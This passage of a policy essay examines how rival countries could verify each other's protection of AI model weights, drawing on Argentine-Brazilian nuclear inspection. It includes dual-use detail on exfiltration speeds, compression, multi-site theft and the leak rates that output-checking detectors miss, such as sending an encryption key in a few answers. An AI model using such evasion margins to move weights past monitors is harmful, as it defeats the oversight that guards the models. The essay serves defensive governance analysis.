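Inspectors could still make some use of registers. A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. Inspectors could use hashes to confirm that each declared copy was the declared model without reading the weights. They could not use hashes to search for stolen copies, because a thief could change the hash by changing a single number in the file. Inspectors could also count storage drives as ABACC counts drums. A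 missing drive would be evidence of a possible theft, but a copy sent over the network would leave every drive in place.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Since they cannot look for a loss, inspectors would have to check how quickly one could happen. Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time to copy it out is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

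8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Amount a thief could copy in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | The whole model, about 320 times over |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | The whole model, 32 times over |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | The whole model, 3 times over |
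| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | About a third of the model |

The IAEA times its inspections by how long a state would need to turn stolen material into bomb parts, which is at least a week even for plutonium metal. Stolen weights need almost no conversion, so a thief with enough chips can run the model as soon as the copy is complete. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Detection is therefore timely only if it comes before the transfer ends.

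Even daily visits would be too late to stop a theft at a gigabit per second. A monthly visit could catch a theft at a megabit per second about a third of the way through, if the inspectors had a way to detect it. The operator would have to keep the total outgoing speed below about 3.1 megabits per second to stop a whole copy from leaving within 30 days. Inspectors would then mainly have to confirm that the limit had held since their last visit.

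Thieves could shorten these times in two ways. They could compress the file first, a method studied in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Shrinking it to a quarter of its size would cut the 93 days to 23. They could also take different pieces from different data centres at once. Ten data centres that each kept to a megabit per second could together lose the whole uncompressed model in just over nine days, so the limit has to apply to all the copies combined.

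A strict bandwidth limit also interferes with ordinary business. One megabit per second carries about 11 gigabytes a day, but companies that run models for customers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, according to Rinberg and colleagues. The limit therefore suits an unreleased model in a research centre much better than a popular chatbot.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a way to ease this conflict. Text compresses much better than model weights do, so operators could compress answers before they leave the building and set a lower limit on outgoing data. The most capable models might send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the customer. That might protect the strong model well, but the customer would no longer receive text written by the strong model.

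Rinberg and colleagues would instead check the model's answers. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word, using calculated probabilities and a random number. A second computer with the same model, prompt and random numbers should make almost exactly the same choices. If hackers control the first computer and hide fragments of the weights in its answers, they have to change some of those choices, and comparing the two computers' answers reveals the changes. Small rounding differences between machines also cause mismatches, so a thief could still hide a little data among them.

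In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this room amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief could then take at most

1,000 × 0.005 = 5 gigabytes a day,

and would need 200 days instead of one. By then the model might be out of date. The terabyte figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the tests was much smaller. The second computer also needs the weights, so it is one more copy for the operator to guard and the inspectors to check.

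### Seals, limiters and alarms

ABACC's seals and cameras would transfer more easily. Inspectors could seal server cabinets and unused ports, and film anyone who entered the hall. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that monitoring equipment for AI agreements should be tamper-evident, as in IAEA verification, rather than tamper-proof. That standard is realistic for cabinets but less reassuring for weights, because a thief who broke a seal just after a visit could use the copied weights for weeks before an inspector found the damage. Seals would need to send reports automatically, as some of ABACC's equipment already does.

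A seal on a cabinet also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights out over the network cable that the servers need, so the cable needs a device that limits its speed. Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for AI treaties is also the least developed. For example, chips that count their own calculations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A speed limiter is much simpler. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. They want this mainly to stop data centres from joining up for a secret training run, but it would also slow down the theft of weights.

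ABACC's procedure for anomalies would be far too slow to stop a theft of model weights, because unresolved cases go to its Commission. A thief copying the weights at a gigabit per second would finish before the Commission could meet. The operator's own equipment would have to cut the connection automatically, and the joint agency could investigate afterwards.

Automatic alarms can cause trouble between rivals, because each false one may look like evidence of a breach. Suppose an honest data centre runs a daily test with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in 100 days is

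1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) offers a better test for a model's answers. It adds up evidence from one answer to the next and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level chosen in advance, however long it runs.

The test can miss very slow leaks. Some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or piece of a word) went undetected through the experiment's 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token and 1,000 tokens per answer, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 270 billion answers, so the test would have far longer to detect the leak. But the same leak could carry a 256-bit encryption key in nine answers, and that key might unlock a copy of the weights stored somewhere else.

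The agreement would also need a rule for countries that refuse to let inspectors investigate an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to co-operate as a breach in itself, following the precedent of nuclear non-proliferation. This is sensible if inspectors have asked only for what the agreement allows. But a country that had just suffered a break-in might have an honest reason to keep foreigners away until it had repaired the damage.

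### Inspectors who could use what they learn

An engineer who spends a week checking a data centre's defences learns where they are weak. Even if the inspectors are honest, their government may question them when they get home. ABACC's secrecy rules depend on each country punishing its own nationals who break them, and a government that had ordered the spying would be very unlikely to do so.

Under managed access at Resende, screens could cover the centrifuge bearings and leave most of the pipes and valves in view. Verifying weight security is harder because inspectors need to see the same defences that the inspected state needs to keep secret.

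Some defences still work when an enemy knows all about them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over a connection, nobody can have stolen more than that through it, whatever method they used. A rival could therefore learn the connection's speed limit without getting any closer to getting around it. But a thief who knows what sets off an alarm can stay just below that threshold. An agreement between rivals should rely as much as possible on slow cables, locked cabinets and two-person approval, and let the operator keep the alarm settings secret.

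Inspectors could also judge security by the outcome of a staged theft. An operator could put a terabyte of random numbers where the weights would normally be and hire a team to try to steal it. The inspectors would learn whether the team succeeded and how long it took, but not what methods it used. Failure would be only moderately reassuring, since a foreign intelligence service might be much more skilled. If the team succeeded, the inspectors' government would learn that a break-in was possible, so the operator would need time to fix the problem before reporting it.

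Both sides would have to trust the equipment too. A visiting country that supplied the speed limiter could build in a secret way out for the data, and a host that supplied it could make the limit easy to switch off. Baker and colleagues propose using devices that both sides have examined. One way to examine them is to take apart a random sample. Suppose the host delivers 20 limiters, 5 of them altered, and the visitors take apart 10 before the rest go into use. The chance that they miss all 5 is about 1.6 per cent. If the host has altered only one, the chance of missing it is 50 per cent. A flaw in the common design would be in all 20, and inspectors could still fail to spot it.

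Some plans for AI agreements include jointly trusted data centres, a more ambitious version of the same idea. Scher and Thiergart call them "a tall order". Some chips can already run code that both sides have approved without showing either side the data, but they may not be secure enough against a government. A shared data centre also has a drawback for weight security, because any check that needs the model puts another copy of it in a building that a rival has access to.

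### METR's access to Anthropic

Rival governments might prefer inspectors who work for neither of them. The nearest working example is at Anthropic, whose *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows outsiders the evidence and lets them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

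春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news article, that the six METR evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic cannot see some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic says it withholds model design because evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other firms, and because the design is dangerous to leak but seldom matters for judging risk. If it does matter, staff can share it with special approval. The six work under an enforceable contract and apart from METR's other employees.

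This is a reasonable form of managed access for judging how a model behaves. It would not solve the disclosure problem for weight security, because inspectors would need to know how the weights are protected, even if they didn't need to know the model's design. A joint agency could still copy the isolated team and the contract.

The publication terms between Anthropic and METR show how hard outside confirmation would be. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. METR may tell readers what access it had. Anthropic had broader rights over METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main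 conclusions and describe what was missing.

The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about those redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A rival government would probably get no more than a friendly parliament did. The IAEA takes its own measurements in Argentina and Brazil rather than relying on ABACC's word, but Anthropic's terms do not give anyone a similar right to check METR's work.

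METR also works under agreements with American companies, so a government that feared American control of AI might not regard it as neutral. Any inspectorate that knows many companies' secrets also attracts thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but considered both incidents near-misses.

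Neutral expertise may also be expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, compared with ABACC's budget of $3 million in 2004, though the companies' investment covers much more than security. The announcement also says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could help.

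### Which countries could be peers

Mutual inspection between equals requires both countries to have something to inspect. The United States and China have most of the model weights worth guarding, but each has more reason to suspect the other of theft than to suspect any other country. Other countries also expect these two to write the rules.

The countries most likely to object to those rules have few advanced models of their own. Many rely on published weights, as Gomes wants Brazil to do, and those need no guarding because anyone can download them. Argentina and Brazil each had an enrichment plant for the other to inspect, but if a government followed Gomes's advice and opened all its data centres, its neighbour would find almost no weights that needed guarding.

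Guarding a closed model does little good if an equally capable one is free to download, so the duty to protect models would have to cover only closed models well ahead of the published ones. The duty would end for each model once published ones caught up. A country that was behind might also refuse inspection until it had caught up, as Brazil did in the 1980s.

Countries that host foreign companies' models are another group of possible peers. A company may serve foreign customers from data centres near them, which puts its weights on machines in countries that had no part in the training. Gomes counted 52 cloud regions with AI chips outside the United States and China. If the American government set conditions for keeping closed models abroad, the host countries would be in much the same position as Argentina and Brazil were when suppliers set conditions for nuclear exports. They would share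 a complaint, and each would have data centres for the others to inspect.

### A hypothetical arrangement for Argentina and Brazil

No government or researcher is known to have proposed the following arrangement. It is an invented illustration, and all its figures are assumptions. Argentina and Brazil sign a treaty on data centres in their territory that hold closed models above an agreed level of capability, whoever owns them. A small joint agency checks five duties:

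| Duty of the host country | What inspectors check | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every site and authorised copy | Hashes, and a random sample of storage drives | The weights |
| Make a full copy take at least 90 days to leave, counting all sites together | Every outgoing cable and its sealed limiter | Customers' data |
| Require two people to approve access | A random sample of log entries | Names and passwords |
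| Cut the connection after an alarm and tell the agency within a day | Alarm records and surprise drills | The weakness, until the operator has fixed it |
| Keep the country's own agencies from copying the weights | Staff interviews and complaints from the owner | Unrelated intelligence work |

For a 1-terabyte model, the 90-day rule limits total outgoing data to about one megabit per second. Busy commercial services could not work at that speed, so they would also have to check their answers, as Rinberg and colleagues propose.

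Each country lends 20 inspectors from its universities, banks and regulators, and they inspect only the other country's sites. For two years after their last mission they may not work for an AI developer or an intelligence service. Specialists from a third country repeat one inspection in ten and publish their own conclusion, so that other governments don't have to rely only on what the two countries report.

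With ten sites, four visits a year, four inspectors per visit and five days each, including preparation, the work comes to

10 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 800 inspector-days a year,

slightly less than ABACC's total in 2023. The budget might look like this:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 800 inspector-days at $2,000 | $1.6 million |
| Permanent staff of 12 at $150,000 | $1.8 million |
| One simulated theft per site at $300,000 | $3.0 million |
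| Equipment at $200,000 per site | $2.0 million |
| Total | $8.4 million |

The specialists from the third country would add to the cost of the inspections. Operators would also have to cover the cost of their own security and of slower connections, which could easily be more than that of the inspections. In return, the two countries might attract data centres that would otherwise go elsewhere, and they would not have to admit American inspectors.

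The first objection to this arrangement is that Argentina might have little reason to expose a theft by Brazil. Cross-inspection works when a violation would hurt the inspectors' own country, and Argentine inspectors had strong reason to look for a Brazilian bomb. But if a Brazilian agency copied an American company's model, Argentina might not be harmed and might even ask for a copy. The main victim would be the company, which would have no seat in the inspection agency.

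An American developer can more simply inspect the machines that run its own model, write its security terms into the contract with the data centre, or keep its best models in the United States. Foreign nuclear suppliers had no right to enter Argentina's and Brazil's own plants. The developer would probably take these precautions whether or not the two governments inspected each other, and the American government would probably still want its own check. Argentina and Brazil would then be paying for extra inspections and following someone else's standard, which is close to the position they objected to in 1968.

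A developer may find it hard to discover that a host government has secretly ordered local staff to hand over a model. The joint agency could help in a way that a contract cannot, because its inspectors from the neighboring country might hear of the order. But they would report it only if their own government minded. Argentina would have a much stronger reason to mind if Brazil were guarding a powerful closed model that criminals could steal and use against both countries, and the same would be true for Brazil if Argentina held the model. Neither country is known to have trained such a model.
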